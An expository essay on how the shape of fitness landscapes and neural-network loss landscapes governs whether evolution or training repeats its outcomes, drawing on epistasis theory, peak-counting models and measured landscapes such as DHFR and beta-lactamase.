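# How the structure of fitness landscapes and loss landscapes makes outcomes repeatable

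## What are fitness and loss landscapes, and when does an outcome count as repeated?

A fitness landscape assigns every possible genotype of an organism a number, its rate of reproduction. A loss landscape assigns every possible setting of a neural network's adjustable numbers a score for the size of the network's errors. Biologists use fitness landscapes to reason about where natural selection takes a population, and machine-learning researchers use loss landscapes to reason about where training takes a network. Selection and training both involve chance, and both start at one point on the landscape and move in small steps towards better scores. Whether a second run would end at the same place depends on the shape of the landscape and on what counts as the same place.

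### Fitness landscapes

A genotype is the heritable sequence of an organism or a molecule. The phenotype is the form or function that the sequence produces, such as the shape of a protein or the ability to digest a sugar. Fitness is the rate at which carriers of the genotype reproduce. The idea of a fitness landscape assumes that, in a fixed environment, an organism's growth rate is a function of its genome (Lobkovsky and Koonin 2012, *Replaying the Tape of Life*). If the environment changes, for example when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, the same genotypes have different fitnesses, so the landscape changes too.

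The American geneticist Sewall Wright presented the idea of a fitness landscape in 1932, at a congress in Ithaca, New York. He began with a network in which each node was one combination of gene variants and each link was one genetic change, as Dietrich and Skipper (2015) explain in *A Shifting Terrain*, their history of the concept. Wright's largest drawing covered five genes with two variants each, which makes 32 combinations. Each combination is one step from five others and two steps from ten. He estimated that a real organism has about 10^1000 possible combinations, as a thousand genes with ten variants each would produce, and that an accurate picture would need about 9,000 dimensions.

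Wright then added fitness as height and drew the result as a contour map with peaks and valleys. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, quotes Wright's view that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", though higher peaks may lie beyond the valleys. On such a landscape, the peak a population reaches depends on where it starts. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher doubted that the landscape has many separate peaks. He argued in a 1931 letter to Wright that stable peaks become rarer as the number of dimensions grows, and he thought a single peak with ridges more likely. If Fisher was right, every population would climb toward the same peak. Biologists often call a landscape with many peaks rugged, and they need models and measurements to find out how rugged real landscapes are.

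Pigliucci considers the hill picture deeply flawed. The contour map looks continuous, but no measure of distance can arrange genotypes on a flat sheet so that all neighbours touch. A valley that seems to block the way in two dimensions may also have a way around it in thousands of dimensions. It is safer to define the terms on the network.

A peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours. An adaptive walk is a series of single mutations that each raise fitness, ending at a peak. This model treats the whole population as one point on the network, which is reasonable when mutations are rare, because each new mutation spreads through the population or dies out before the next one arrives. When mutations are common, several competing variants coexist, and Lobkovsky and Koonin picture the population as a cloud that moves along many routes at once.

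Epistasis is the dependence of a mutation's effect on which other mutations are present. Two mutations are enough to show it. Write the original genotype as ab, the two single mutants as Ab and aB, and the double mutant as AB, and suppose the following fitnesses:

| Genotype | Fitness without epistasis | Fitness with sign epistasis |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ab | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| aB | 1.02 | 1.02 |
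| AB | 1.03 | 0.99 |

In the middle column, mutation A adds 0.01 whether or not B is present. Both routes from ab to AB go uphill all the way, and AB is the only peak. In the right-hand column, A raises fitness on its own but lowers it from 1.02 to 0.99 when B is present. B likewise helps on its own and harms when A is present. Epistasis that turns a helpful mutation into a harmful one, or the reverse, is called sign epistasis. Here it creates two peaks, Ab and aB, and an adaptive walk from ab stops after one step at whichever peak it reaches.

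### Loss landscapes

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and large networks have billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the training examples. Each setting of all the weights is a point on the loss landscape, and the loss is its height, so lower is better. A minimum is a setting with lower loss than the settings around it.

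Training usually starts from random weights and follows the slope. At each step the training program computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight, and applies the rule

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over all the training data would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch of examples. Each estimate is slightly wrong, in a direction that depends on which examples are in the batch. The random seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the data.

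Evolution climbs a fitness landscape and training descends a loss landscape, but the direction makes no difference. Dietrich and Skipper describe how the French engineer Armand Janet drew species in 1895 as points that settle into the valleys of a curve, with selection acting like gravity. A more substantial difference is that a genotype has a finite list of neighbours, and a mutation typically moves to one of them, while weights vary continuously and one training step can adjust all of them together.

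### Three meanings of "basin"

People in both fields use "basin" to mean roughly the region that belongs to a peak or a minimum. Their exact definitions vary, and the meaning of a claim about repeated outcomes depends on which one is used.

In biology, a peak's basin of attraction is commonly defined as the set of all genotypes that can reach the peak through some series of uphill steps. These basins can overlap. In the right-hand column of the table, ab can go uphill to either peak, Ab or aB, and so can AB, by losing one of its two mutations. Both genotypes therefore lie in both basins, so knowing that a population started at one of them is not enough to predict which peak it will reach.

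For a deterministic process, a basin is the set of starting points from which descent leads to one particular minimum. A landscape with a single weight w and a loss of (w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and +1, with a ridge at 0. If the steps are small enough, descent from any positive start ends at +1 and descent from any negative start ends at −1, so the basins don't overlap. Basins in a fitness landscape are also separate if we assume that a population always takes the largest gain available. Under that rule, ab and AB both go to aB, and the basin of Ab shrinks to Ab itself. Stochastic gradient descent is not deterministic, so a run that starts close to the ridge may cross it because of one unrepresentative batch.

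The third usage is looser and comes from work on trained networks. Researchers measure the loss along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. The loss barrier is the largest rise above a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, researchers often say that the networks lie in the same basin, a property called linear mode connectivity.

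This usage does not divide the landscape into regions. For example, a network with two weights, x and y, might multiply its input by xy and have the task of outputting zero when the input is 1. Its loss is then (xy)², which is zero wherever either weight is zero. The straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 0) crosses no barrier, and neither does the line from (0, 0) to (0, 1), so each pair of points shares a "basin". But the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (½, ½), where the loss is 1/16, so those two points do not share one. Under the deterministic definition, no two of the three points belong together, because the slope at each is zero and descent does not move them.

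### Four levels of agreement

Even after we identify the basins, two runs can agree in one respect and differ in another. Researchers mostly compare runs at four levels.

| Level | Two evolved populations | Two trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Equal fitness | Equal loss |
| Function | Same phenotype | Same output for every input |
| Mechanism | Same genes or molecular changes behind the phenotype | Same internal steps behind the outputs |
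| Exact configuration | Identical sequences | Identical weights |

Outcomes that agree on a lower row also agree on the rows above it, provided that the environment or the data are the same, but outcomes that agree on a higher row can differ on a lower one. Two image classifiers may each label 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and still give different answers on 200 of them, if their mistakes fall on different pictures. The two-weight network outputs zero at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but by different mechanisms. At (1, 0) the first weight passes the signal on and the second sets it to zero, while at (0, 1) the first weight has already set it to zero. Outcomes that share a mechanism can also differ trivially in their exact configuration. Reordering the neurons within a layer changes the list of weights but not the computation, and many single-letter changes in DNA leave the encoded protein unchanged.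 Genotypes that share a phenotype or a fitness can form long chains, each one mutation from the next, which biologists call neutral networks.

Whether evolution repeated itself can depend on the level at which we compare outcomes. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* describes an experiment in which 115 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, descended from a strain adapted to 37 °C, grew at 42.2 °C for 2,000 generations. Every population ended up surviving and reproducing better in the heat than its ancestor. According to Lobkovsky and Koonin, the mutations tended to fall in a small number of genes or functional units, but rarely at the same position in the DNA.

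This pattern is common. In their review *Evolutionary Repeatability of Emergent Properties of Ecological Communities*, Venkataram and Kryazhimskiy conclude that repeatability is generally lowest for genes and highest for fitness, though they note important exceptions. *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics* (2013), a theoretical study, reports that complex traits generically combine predictable phenotypes with unpredictable genotypes, and that this effect grows with the number of DNA sites that influence the trait. One would expect this, because more sites provide more ways to reach the same trait value.

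### Measuring repeatability

Repeatability is the probability that two independent runs reach the same outcome, at a stated level of description. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that both runs reach the first is p₁ × p₁, the chance that both reach the second is p₂ × p₂, and the total is

repeatability = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

*Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy, 2009) introduced the measure under this name for the routes evolution takes. Ecologists call the same sum Simpson's index of diversity.

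Suppose there are four outcomes, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The repeatability is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. If all four were equally likely, it would be 0.25. With n equally likely outcomes, repeatability is 1/n, so Das and Krug (2022), in *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution*, interpret the inverse of repeatability as an effective number of outcomes. In the first example, this number is 1/0.52, or about 1.9, although four outcomes are possible.

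Now suppose that the three rare outcomes are different sequences with the same phenotype. There are then only two phenotypic outcomes, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and repeatability rises to 0.58. Merging any two outcomes with probabilities p and q replaces p² + q² with (p + q)², which is larger by 2pq. A coarser description can therefore never lower repeatability, and one that puts every outcome into a single class raises it to 1. This makes a repeatability figure hard to interpret unless the level of description is given. High repeatability at the level of fitness, taken alone, may reflect the coarseness of fitness as a description more than any constraint on evolution.

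In the two-mutation example, the repeatability of the end point depends on the shape of the landscape. When gains are small and both mutations arise equally often, the chance that a mutation is the first to take over is proportional to its gain. From ab, A goes first with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, so the sum of squares is 5/9, or about 0.56. Without epistasis, both orders lead to AB, so the path has a repeatability of 0.56 and the end point has a repeatability of 1. With sign epistasis, the first step determines the end point, so the end point's repeatability falls to 0.56.

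Counting the available routes or outcomes is a poor substitute for knowing their probabilities. Roy's example was an enzyme that can make *E. coli* resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. Weinreich and colleagues had built all 32 combinations of five mutations in the enzyme and found that 18 of the 120 possible orders of acquiring them raise resistance at every step. If those 18 paths were equally likely, path repeatability would be 5.6%. Roy obtained 7.8% assuming that every improving mutation has the same chance of spreading, and 20.9% assuming that larger improvements have a better chance. Allowing mutations to revert adds nine paths, but these are so improbable that the first figure fell only to 7.1% and the second hardly changed.

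Das and Krug calculated average repeatability for the first mutation to spread through a population. If the fitness gains of n available mutations follow an exponential distribution, average repeatability is 2/(n + 1), which falls toward zero as n grows. If very large gains are rare but much more common than an exponential distribution allows, so that the probability of a gain of size s falls off as 1/s^(1+α) with α between 0 and 1, average repeatability instead settles near 1 − α as n grows. This happens because one or a few mutations have much larger gains than the rest. Repeatability then varies widely between systems, even when their gains come from the same distribution. In data on 48 beneficial mutations in the same resistance enzyme, Das and Krug found that the effective number of mutations was about half the actual number at the lowest dose of cefotaxime and smaller at higher doses.

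Researchers running an experiment don't know the outcome probabilities, so they have to estimate repeatability from a limited number of runs. The simplest estimate is the fraction of pairs of runs that match. Twelve runs make 66 pairs, and if all twelve end differently, the estimate is zero, though the true value could still be modestly above zero. Summing the squares of the observed frequencies would instead give 1/12, an overestimate that comes entirely from comparing each run with itself.

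The measure also needs adjusting when outcomes are continuous. Two networks trained from independent random weights will practically never finish with identical weights, so the measure is close to zero and uninformative when it compares exact weights. Researchers can instead sort outcomes into classes or report the average similarity between pairs of runs. Venkataram and Kryazhimskiy list both options and caution that the result may depend on how one defines the classes, and that a similarity score may miss something relevant.

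### Replaying life's tape

Much of the interest in these questions goes back to a thought experiment that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed in *Wonderful Life* (1989): rewind the tape of life to some point in the past, let it run again and "see if the repetition looks at all like the original". Gould expected a radically different result. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty found two separate claims in what Gould said about contingency. The first, unpredictability, is that chance events, such as the order in which mutations arise, can lead to different outcomes from the same starting point. The second, causal dependence, is that different starting points lead to different outcomes even under similar selection. Beatty's counterexample to the second is a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its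 position doesn't show where it started. Gould did not always keep the two claims apart. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, Beatty points to one passage in which the replay begins from an identical starting point and another in which someone first alters an early event slightly.

Both kinds of contingency occur in the two-mutation example with sign epistasis. A population starting at ab reaches one of the two peaks by chance, while a population already at Ab or aB stays there, so its outcome depends on where it started. Repeatability as the sum of squares, computed for runs from one fixed start, measures only the effect of chance. Detecting dependence on the start requires comparing runs from different starts. Machine-learning experiments easily mix the two effects, because a new random seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the data.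 Keeping the initial weights fixed and reshuffling only the data isolates the effect of chance during training.

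## Do many peaks make the destination unpredictable?

In the two-mutation example, a second peak was enough to make the end point uncertain, and landscapes with more sites can have thousands of peaks. The evidence that many peaks make the exact destination hard to predict is stronger than the evidence that they make high fitness hard to reach.

### Three model landscapes

Theorists study ruggedness on artificial landscapes whose properties they can set. The simplest is the house-of-cards model, in which every genotype has an independent random fitness, so two genotypes that differ by one mutation are no more alike in fitness than two that differ at every site. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, consider this biologically unrealistic, but biologists compare real data with the model as an extreme case of ruggedness.

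The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model, in which the modeller chooses how rugged the landscape is. A genotype has N sites, and each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own letter and the letters at K other sites. For each site, the modeller draws a random contribution for every combination of those K + 1 letters, then adds up the N contributions to get a genotype's fitness. If K is 0, the best letter at each site doesn't depend on the other sites, so there is a single peak. If K is N − 1, changing one letter changes every contribution, which produces a house-of-cards landscape.

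The Rough Mount Fuji model starts from a cone. The modeller picks a reference genotype as the summit and sets

fitness = −c × (number of sites that differ from the reference) + random noise.

The constant c is the slope of the cone. If the noise is small compared with c, every step towards the reference raises fitness and the reference is the only peak. If c is 0, only the noise remains, which again gives a house-of-cards landscape.

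### How many peaks a random landscape has

The expected number of peaks in a house-of-cards landscape follows from counting neighbours. Take a sequence with L sites and A possible letters at each. A mutation can change any of the L sites to any of the A − 1 other letters, so every genotype has (A − 1)L neighbours. The fitnesses of a genotype and its neighbours all come from the same distribution, so each of these (A − 1)L + 1 genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest, and the probability that a given genotype is a peak is 1/((A − 1)L + 1). There are A^L genotypes, so

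expected number of peaks = A^L / ((A − 1)L + 1).

Two neighbours can't both be peaks, but this doesn't change the sum, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

In the smallest case, two sites with two letters each give four genotypes, which we can place at the corners of a square. The fittest corner is always a peak. There is a second peak only if the second-fittest genotype sits diagonally opposite, which happens one time in three. The average is therefore 4/3 peaks, which matches the formula. For nine sites with the four letters of DNA, the formula gives an average of 262,144/28, or about 9,362 peaks. The number of peaks varies little among random landscapes of this size, with a standard deviation of about 63 according to Pahujani and Krug's variance formula.

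Pahujani and Krug argue that this result is enough to resolve the disagreement between Wright and Fisher. Fisher was right that peaks become rarer as the sequence gets longer. With 100 DNA letters, only one genotype in 301 is a peak. But the number of genotypes grows much faster than the share of peaks shrinks, so the whole landscape has about 5 × 10^57 peaks, in line with Wright's view.

Most of these peaks disappear if neighbouring genotypes have similar fitnesses. An NK landscape in *Critical properties of complex fitness landscapes* (2010), with 20 two-letter sites and K = 4, has 679 peaks among its 1,048,576 genotypes, while a house-of-cards landscape of the same size would have about 49,900. According to *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026), the expected number of peaks in landscapes of a given size with no special structure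 depends only on the correlation between a mutation's effect in one genotype and its effect in a neighbouring one. The weaker this correlation is, the more peaks there are.

The number of peaks does not determine how easily a population can climb to a high one. *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013) gives a simple example. Suppose we take a random landscape and give one genotype the highest fitness and the genotype that differs from it at every site the lowest, leaving the rest random. If there are three or more sites, with two possible letters at each, the expected number of peaks stays the same, but the landscape's accessibility changes dramatically.

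The two adjustable models also differ in how accessible distant genotypes are. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) explains that long NK landscapes with a small K have relatively few peaks but almost no uphill routes between distant genotypes. On a long Rough Mount Fuji landscape, by contrast, even a slight slope makes the reference genotype accessible with high probability.

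Peaks are easy to reach even on house-of-cards landscapes. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2026 calculation by Oros and Krug that an average peak's basin contains about 52.8% of all genotypes when sequences are long and use four letters. Basins can overlap in this calculation, and they must overlap heavily if there are thousands of them and each covers half the landscape. The average share of genotypes in a basin equals the average share of peaks that a genotype can reach, because both equal the fraction of genotype–peak pairs in which the genotype can reach the peak. On average, a starting genotype on such a landscape can therefore reach more than half of the peaks, so when there are many peaks, the starting point leaves many destinations possible.

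### A nearly complete map of nine DNA letters

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured the fitness of almost all 4^9 = 262,144 versions of a nine-letter stretch of DNA in *E. coli*. The stretch encodes three successive amino acids, numbers 26 to 28, in dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the bacterium needs for its metabolism and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Changes to these amino acids can make the bacterium resistant.

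The researchers used CRISPR gene editing to build a library of bacteria with these versions. They grew six parallel cultures in a dose of trimethoprim that halves growth, and sequenced the DNA before and after growth. A version that became more common relative to the normal (wild-type) gene had a higher fitness. They measured the fitness of 261,382 versions, or 99.7% of the total.

About 93% of the genotypes had very low fitness, similar to that of genes with two premature stop signals, so the researchers classed them as nonfunctional. They then built a network from the 18,029 functional genotypes and every nonfunctional genotype one mutation away from a functional one, and analysed its largest connected part. That part contains 135,178 genotypes.

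This part has 514 peaks, of which 408 are less fit than the wild type. The researchers classed 74 as high, and bacteria with these genotypes are at least 100 times as resistant to trimethoprim as the wild type. The remaining 32 lie in between.

Papkou and colleagues then simulated a million populations, each starting from a random genotype and evolving one mutation at a time. High peaks are only 14% of all peaks, but 76.5% of the populations ended on one. In a more realistic simulation, with several variants competing inside each population, 73.1% did.

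The low peaks stopped few populations because they have tiny basins. The median basin of a low peak contains 28 genotypes, while that of a high peak contains 93,597, or 69% of the landscape. Much of this difference comes from the amino acid at position 27. Almost all functional versions of the enzyme, including all 74 high peaks, have one of two chemically similar amino acids there, aspartate or glutamate. Acquiring either one greatly increases fitness, and 78% of the walks that reached a high peak began with this step.

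Uphill routes connect 104,496 genotypes, or 77% of the landscape, to more than one high peak. Papkou and colleagues describe these genotypes as effectively one enormous shared basin. Any two high peaks share, on average, about 90% of the genotypes in their basins, and 47.5% of all genotypes can reach every one of the 74 high peaks.

To test how much this freedom matters, the researchers ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 random starting points. The walks from one starting point reached about 30 different high peaks on average, and about 36% of the walks ended at the most common one. If every walk from a given start reached a high peak and exactly 36% ended at the most common one, the probability that two walks would end at the same peak would be between 0.13 and 0.34, depending on how evenly the other walks were divided among the remaining peaks.

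In the same simulations, 209 of the 1,000 starting points never led to a high peak. About 76.5% of walks from random starts reach one, so walks from the other 791 must succeed about 97% of the time. Whether a population reaches high fitness therefore depends mainly on where it starts, but which high peak it reaches depends largely on chance.

So strong resistance was fairly predictable, as was having aspartate or glutamate at position 27, but the exact sequence was not. On average, two of the 514 peaks differ at 6.67 of the nine letters, about as many as two randomly chosen genotypes.

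Which high peak a population reaches may matter later. Threonine at position 26, glutamate at position 27 and arginine at position 28 all occur among the high peaks, but only the first two protect bacteria against a chemically modified version of trimethoprim. Two populations that are equally resistant to trimethoprim could fare quite differently if a doctor switched to the modified drug. The map also describes only one environment, as Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* points out.

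### How rugged is the DHFR landscape?

Papkou and colleagues wrote that a completely random landscape would have a similar number of peaks to this one, but Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, found that the comparison was wrong. Papkou and colleagues had called the landscape highly rugged, and Krug and Oros (2023), in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, also describe it as combining high ruggedness with high accessibility. If the landscape were as disordered as a random one, it would be remarkable that three-quarters of populations reached the top 14% of peaks.

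The original calculation multiplied the 18,029 functional genotypes by 1/28, the share of genotypes that are peaks in a random landscape. The result is 644, not far above the observed 514. But the figure of 1/28 assumes that the fitnesses of a genotype's 27 neighbours come from the same distribution as its own, which isn't true of functional genotypes. The connections that Papkou and colleagues counted imply that a functional genotype has only about 18 functional neighbours on average. It is fitter than its non-functional neighbours by definition, so its chance of being a peak is higher than 1/28.

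Li and Zhang replaced the calculation with shuffling. They reassigned the measured fitness values to genotypes at random, counted the peaks, and averaged over 30 repetitions. The answer depends heavily on which values one shuffles:

| Landscape and method | Observed peaks | Peaks expected at random | Observed as share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysed part, original calculation | 514 | 644 | 80% |
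| Analysed part, shuffling functional genotypes only | 514 | 1,487 | 34.6% |
| Analysed part, shuffling all genotypes | 514 | 5,913 | 8.7% |
| Full map, shuffling all genotypes | 4,055 | 9,342 | 43.4% |

Shuffling all the genotypes destroys the strongest regularity in the data, the division between working and broken enzymes, so a low percentage is unsurprising. Shuffling only the functional genotypes preserves this division and tests whether the fitnesses of working enzymes have any further order. Li and Zhang suggest that this may be the more appropriate comparison. The landscape then has about a third as many peaks as a random one, so it is far from maximally rugged by either comparison.

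In the last row, the random expectation of 9,342 agrees well with the formula's 9,362, given that 0.3% of the genotypes are missing. But practically all of the 3,541 additional peaks in the full map are nonfunctional genotypes. A functional genotype has the same neighbours in both versions, because the researchers removed only genotypes with no functional neighbour. Among enzymes that barely work, many differences in fitness are probably measurement noise. Li and Zhang note that random errors make a landscape look more rugged than it is.

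Li and Zhang also repeated the simulated walks. In the analysed part of the map, 76.4% of them reached the top 14% of peaks, almost exactly the original figure. In the full map, 69.1% did. The top 14% of the full map's 4,055 peaks is 567 peaks, but only a little over 100 peaks in that map are fitter than the wild-type enzyme. Most of the top 14% are therefore less fit than the wild type, so the 69.1% figure does not mean that 69.1% of populations became highly resistant.

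The original result is much less surprising once we compare it with a suitable model. Li and Zhang generated Rough Mount Fuji landscapes with a slope of 1 and adjusted the noise until the landscapes had about as many peaks as the real ones. The analysed part of the DHFR map matched a landscape with a noise level (standard deviation) of only 0.5, which they call minimally rugged. The share of walks that reached high peaks was generally larger in the model than in the DHFR data. In complete model landscapes with nine four-letter sites, 96.3% of walks reached the top 14% of peaks at a noise level of 0.5, but only 26.4% did at a noise level of 10, compared with about 25% in house-of-cards landscapes.

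The DHFR result also doesn't generalise. Li and Zhang simulated walks on five other measured landscapes: a sequence that controls how much protein a bacterial gene makes, a yeast RNA, a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, a streptococcal protein that binds antibodies, and part of the coronavirus spike protein. Across these five and DHFR, the probability that a walk reached a peak in the top 14% ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%.

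Papkou and colleagues had suggested that high peaks are easy to reach because they have larger basins. Li and Zhang found that higher peaks tended to have larger basins in all six landscapes, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.97, but this did not guarantee reaching a high peak. The fluorescent protein landscape had the strongest correlation and the lowest probability of reaching one.

Li and Zhang conclude that ruggedness is a major cause of the variation. In a regression on their Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, its coefficient was about 63 times that of the correlation between height and basin size. The evidence from real landscapes is less consistent. The fluorescent protein's landscape has 75 peaks, 12.7% of the random expectation, compared with 43.4% for the full DHFR map. The protein's landscape is much less rugged by this measure, yet its walks reached high peaks less than half as often.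 The reason is hard to identify from six landscapes that differ in length, number of letters and the trait measured.

### An antibody with one dominant site

In the standard NK and Rough Mount Fuji models, no site matters systematically more than the others for epistasis, but in real molecules some sites may. Schulz, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, examined an antibody against SARS-CoV-2. They chose ten sites that often mutate in the antibodies of recovered patients and built all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of mutated and unmutated sites. They displayed each version on the surface of yeast cells and used the amount displayed as a measure of how stably it folds. After they filtered out noise, the landscape had seven peaks, while a random landscape of this size would have about 93.

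Site 53 has a much wider influence than the other sites, and mutating it changes the effects of nearly all the other mutations. This mutation is also the most beneficial single change to the original antibody.

Schulz and colleagues split the landscape into two halves of 512 genotypes, one with site 53 mutated and one without. The mutated half is more rugged and has more peaks, but its highest peak is much easier to reach. Nearly every genotype there has some chance of reaching it, and for about half of them, most simulated walks end up there. In the unmutated half, very few genotypes have an uphill route to the highest peak.

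To test whether the number of peaks could explain this, the researchers generated 50 NK landscapes with K = 2, seven peaks and the same distance between the starting antibody and the highest peak. Simulated populations reached and took over the highest peak in only about half of these landscapes, and very few landscapes came close to the antibody's success rate. Since the number of peaks was the same, the difference must come from the peaks' heights and arrangement.

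Uneven epistasis helped in this case, but I don't expect it to help in general, because the direction of the influential mutation's own effect matters.

The mutation at site 53 is strongly beneficial from the start, so selection brings populations into the half of the landscape where the top is easy to reach. If the mutation had been harmful on its own, selection would have kept them in the other half. Site 50 also has wide-ranging effects, but mutating it lowers ruggedness and blocks routes to the top. That mutation is harmful to the original antibody and is absent from the fittest version.

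The choice of sites may also have biased the result towards a navigable landscape, since all ten come from mutations that had persisted in patients' immune responses. The finding depends on interactions among three sites at a time. When Schulz and colleagues left these out of their model, the mutation at site 53 no longer increased both ruggedness and access to the highest peak.

### Number, height and overlap

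Srivastava and colleagues conclude that no standard measure of a landscape's shape reliably indicates how easily evolution finds high peaks. They propose measuring the outcome directly:

navigational ruggedness = 1 − sum over all peaks of (probability of reaching the peak × its fitness relative to the highest peak).

The measure is 0 if every population reaches the maximum fitness. In simulations on small landscapes with four sites and four letters, it correlated only weakly with the number of peaks for most types of landscape.

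Navigational ruggedness measures how good the destination is, and repeatability measures how consistent it is across runs. Some invented cases show that one does not determine the other. Each row describes runs from one fixed starting point.

| Peaks in the landscape | Where the runs end | Navigational ruggedness | Repeatability of the exact peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 high, 100 half as high | 90% on the high peak, 0.1% on each of the others | 0.05 | 0.81 |
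| 10 equally high | 10% on each peak | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 equally high | All on the same peak | 0 | 1 |
| 1 high, 1 half as high | All on the lower peak | 0.5 | 1 |

The first landscape has by far the most peaks, but its destination is good and fairly predictable because few runs end on the 100 lower peaks. If we know only that a landscape has n peaks, we can conclude only that its repeatability is at least 1/n.

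The second and third landscapes have the same number of peaks at the same height. They differ in whether the starting point lies in all ten basins or in only one.

Runs that end at different peaks differ in fitness only if the peaks differ in height. In the second landscape, two runs usually end at different genotypes but always at the same fitness. In the fourth, every run has the same poor outcome.

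Biologists don't yet know which patterns of epistasis produce many peaks with large, overlapping basins, or how common such landscapes are in nature, according to Srivastava and colleagues.

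## How do interactions between mutations decide which paths are open?

Epistasis creates peaks and also determines the order in which a population can acquire the mutations that lead to them. An adaptive walk can follow a given order only if every mutation raises fitness when it arises. How repeatable the route is therefore depends on how often a mutation that is beneficial in one genotype is harmful in another, and on whether these changes in effect follow a pattern.

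### Magnitude, sign and reciprocal sign epistasis

The amount of epistasis between two mutations is the gap between the double mutant's fitness and the fitness we would expect if the two separate effects simply added up. With F for fitness,

ε = F(AB) − F(Ab) − F(aB) + F(ab).

The effect on the available routes depends less on the size of ε than on whether a mutation's effect changes direction:

| | No epistasis | Magnitude epistasis | Sign epistasis | Reciprocal sign epistasis |
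|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ab | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| aB | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| AB | 1.03 | 1.025 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| ε | 0 | −0.005 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Uphill routes from ab to AB | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Peaks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Magnitude epistasis changes how much a mutation helps but not whether it helps, so both routes stay open. In the sign epistasis column, A is harmful on its own and helpful once B is present, so B has to come first. In the last column, each mutation is harmful without the other, so both routes are closed and ab and AB are separate peaks. The earlier two-mutation example has the same pattern, except that its peaks are at Ab and aB.

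With two mutations, having two peaks requires reciprocal sign epistasis. Neighbours can't both be peaks, so the two peaks must sit at opposite corners of the square formed by the four genotypes, with both other corners lower. Starting from one peak, each mutation therefore lowers fitness if it comes first and raises it if it comes second.

Poelwijk and colleagues proved in 2011 that a landscape of any size with several peaks contains at least one such pair of mutations. A short argument shows why, assuming no two genotypes are equally fit. Among all routes between two peaks, take the one whose lowest point is highest, and call that lowest genotype v. It can't be either peak, because every route out of a peak starts by going down. The genotypes just before and after v on the route, u and w, are both fitter than v. They must differ from v at two different sites, since otherwise they would be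 neighbours and the route could skip v. Let x be the genotype that combines both changes. If x were fitter than v, the route could go through x instead and its lowest point would be higher, which contradicts the choice of route. So x is less fit than v, and each of the two mutations helps on its own in v but harms when the other is present.

The theorem fails if some mutations are neutral, according to *Sign epistasis can be absent in multi-peaked landscapes with neutral mutations*. Suppose there are three sites with two letters each, and 000 and 111 have a fitness of 2 while the other six genotypes have a fitness of 1. Both 000 and 111 are peaks, but no square of four genotypes contains both, so no pair of mutations shows reciprocal sign epistasis. Reciprocal sign epistasis appears only if we treat two of the mutations as a single change. Real data have a similar problem, because measurement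 noise can make a small effect indistinguishable from zero.

A pair of mutations can show reciprocal sign epistasis in a landscape with a single peak, because a change at another site may open a way around the valley, so the converse of the theorem is false. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* describes a landscape of all 160,000 combinations of 20 amino acids at four sites in a streptococcal protein. Reciprocal sign epistasis blocked many of the direct paths, but populations could get around these obstacles by gaining a mutation and later losing it.

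### Eighteen paths out of 120

Five mutations in one beta-lactamase enzyme together increase bacterial resistance to an antibiotic about 100,000-fold. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) found in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* that 18 of the 120 possible orders of these mutations are open. Without sign epistasis, all 120 would be open. Roy later used the 18 open orders to measure repeatability.

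A few interactions can close most of the orders. Suppose mutation A helps only if B is already present. This closes the half of the 120 orders in which A comes before B, so 60 remain. If C also helps only after D, 30 remain. If instead B helps only after C, the three mutations must arise in the order C, B, A, and 20 remain.

In the beta-lactamase, four of the five mutations fail to increase resistance in some combinations. Weinreich and colleagues suggest this happens because a single mutation affects several physical properties of the enzyme. For instance, a mutation could make an enzyme better at breaking down a drug but less stable, and so help only after another mutation has stabilized it. They also report that many of the 18 open paths have a negligible probability, and the Harvard Gazette (2006) reported that only about 10 give bacteria a meaningful advantage. Weinreich and colleagues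 concluded that the "protein tape of life may be largely reproducible and even predictable".

That conclusion concerns the route between two genotypes the researchers chose in advance. We can't infer from it how many other peaks a population could have reached, and five mutations are few compared with the number available in a whole genome.

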